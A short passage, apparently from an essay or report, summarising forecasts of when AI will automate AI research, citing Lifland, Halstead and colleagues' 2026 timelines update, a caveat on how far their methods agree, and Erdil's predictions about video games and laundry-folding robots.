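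Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. They then used several methods to estimate when AI would replace human researchers, and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the methods extend recent trends at Anthropic, and METR itself would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

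Some of these forecasts will be easy to check soon. Lifland and colleagues expect the automated researcher by the end of 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Erdil expects that in the same year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.
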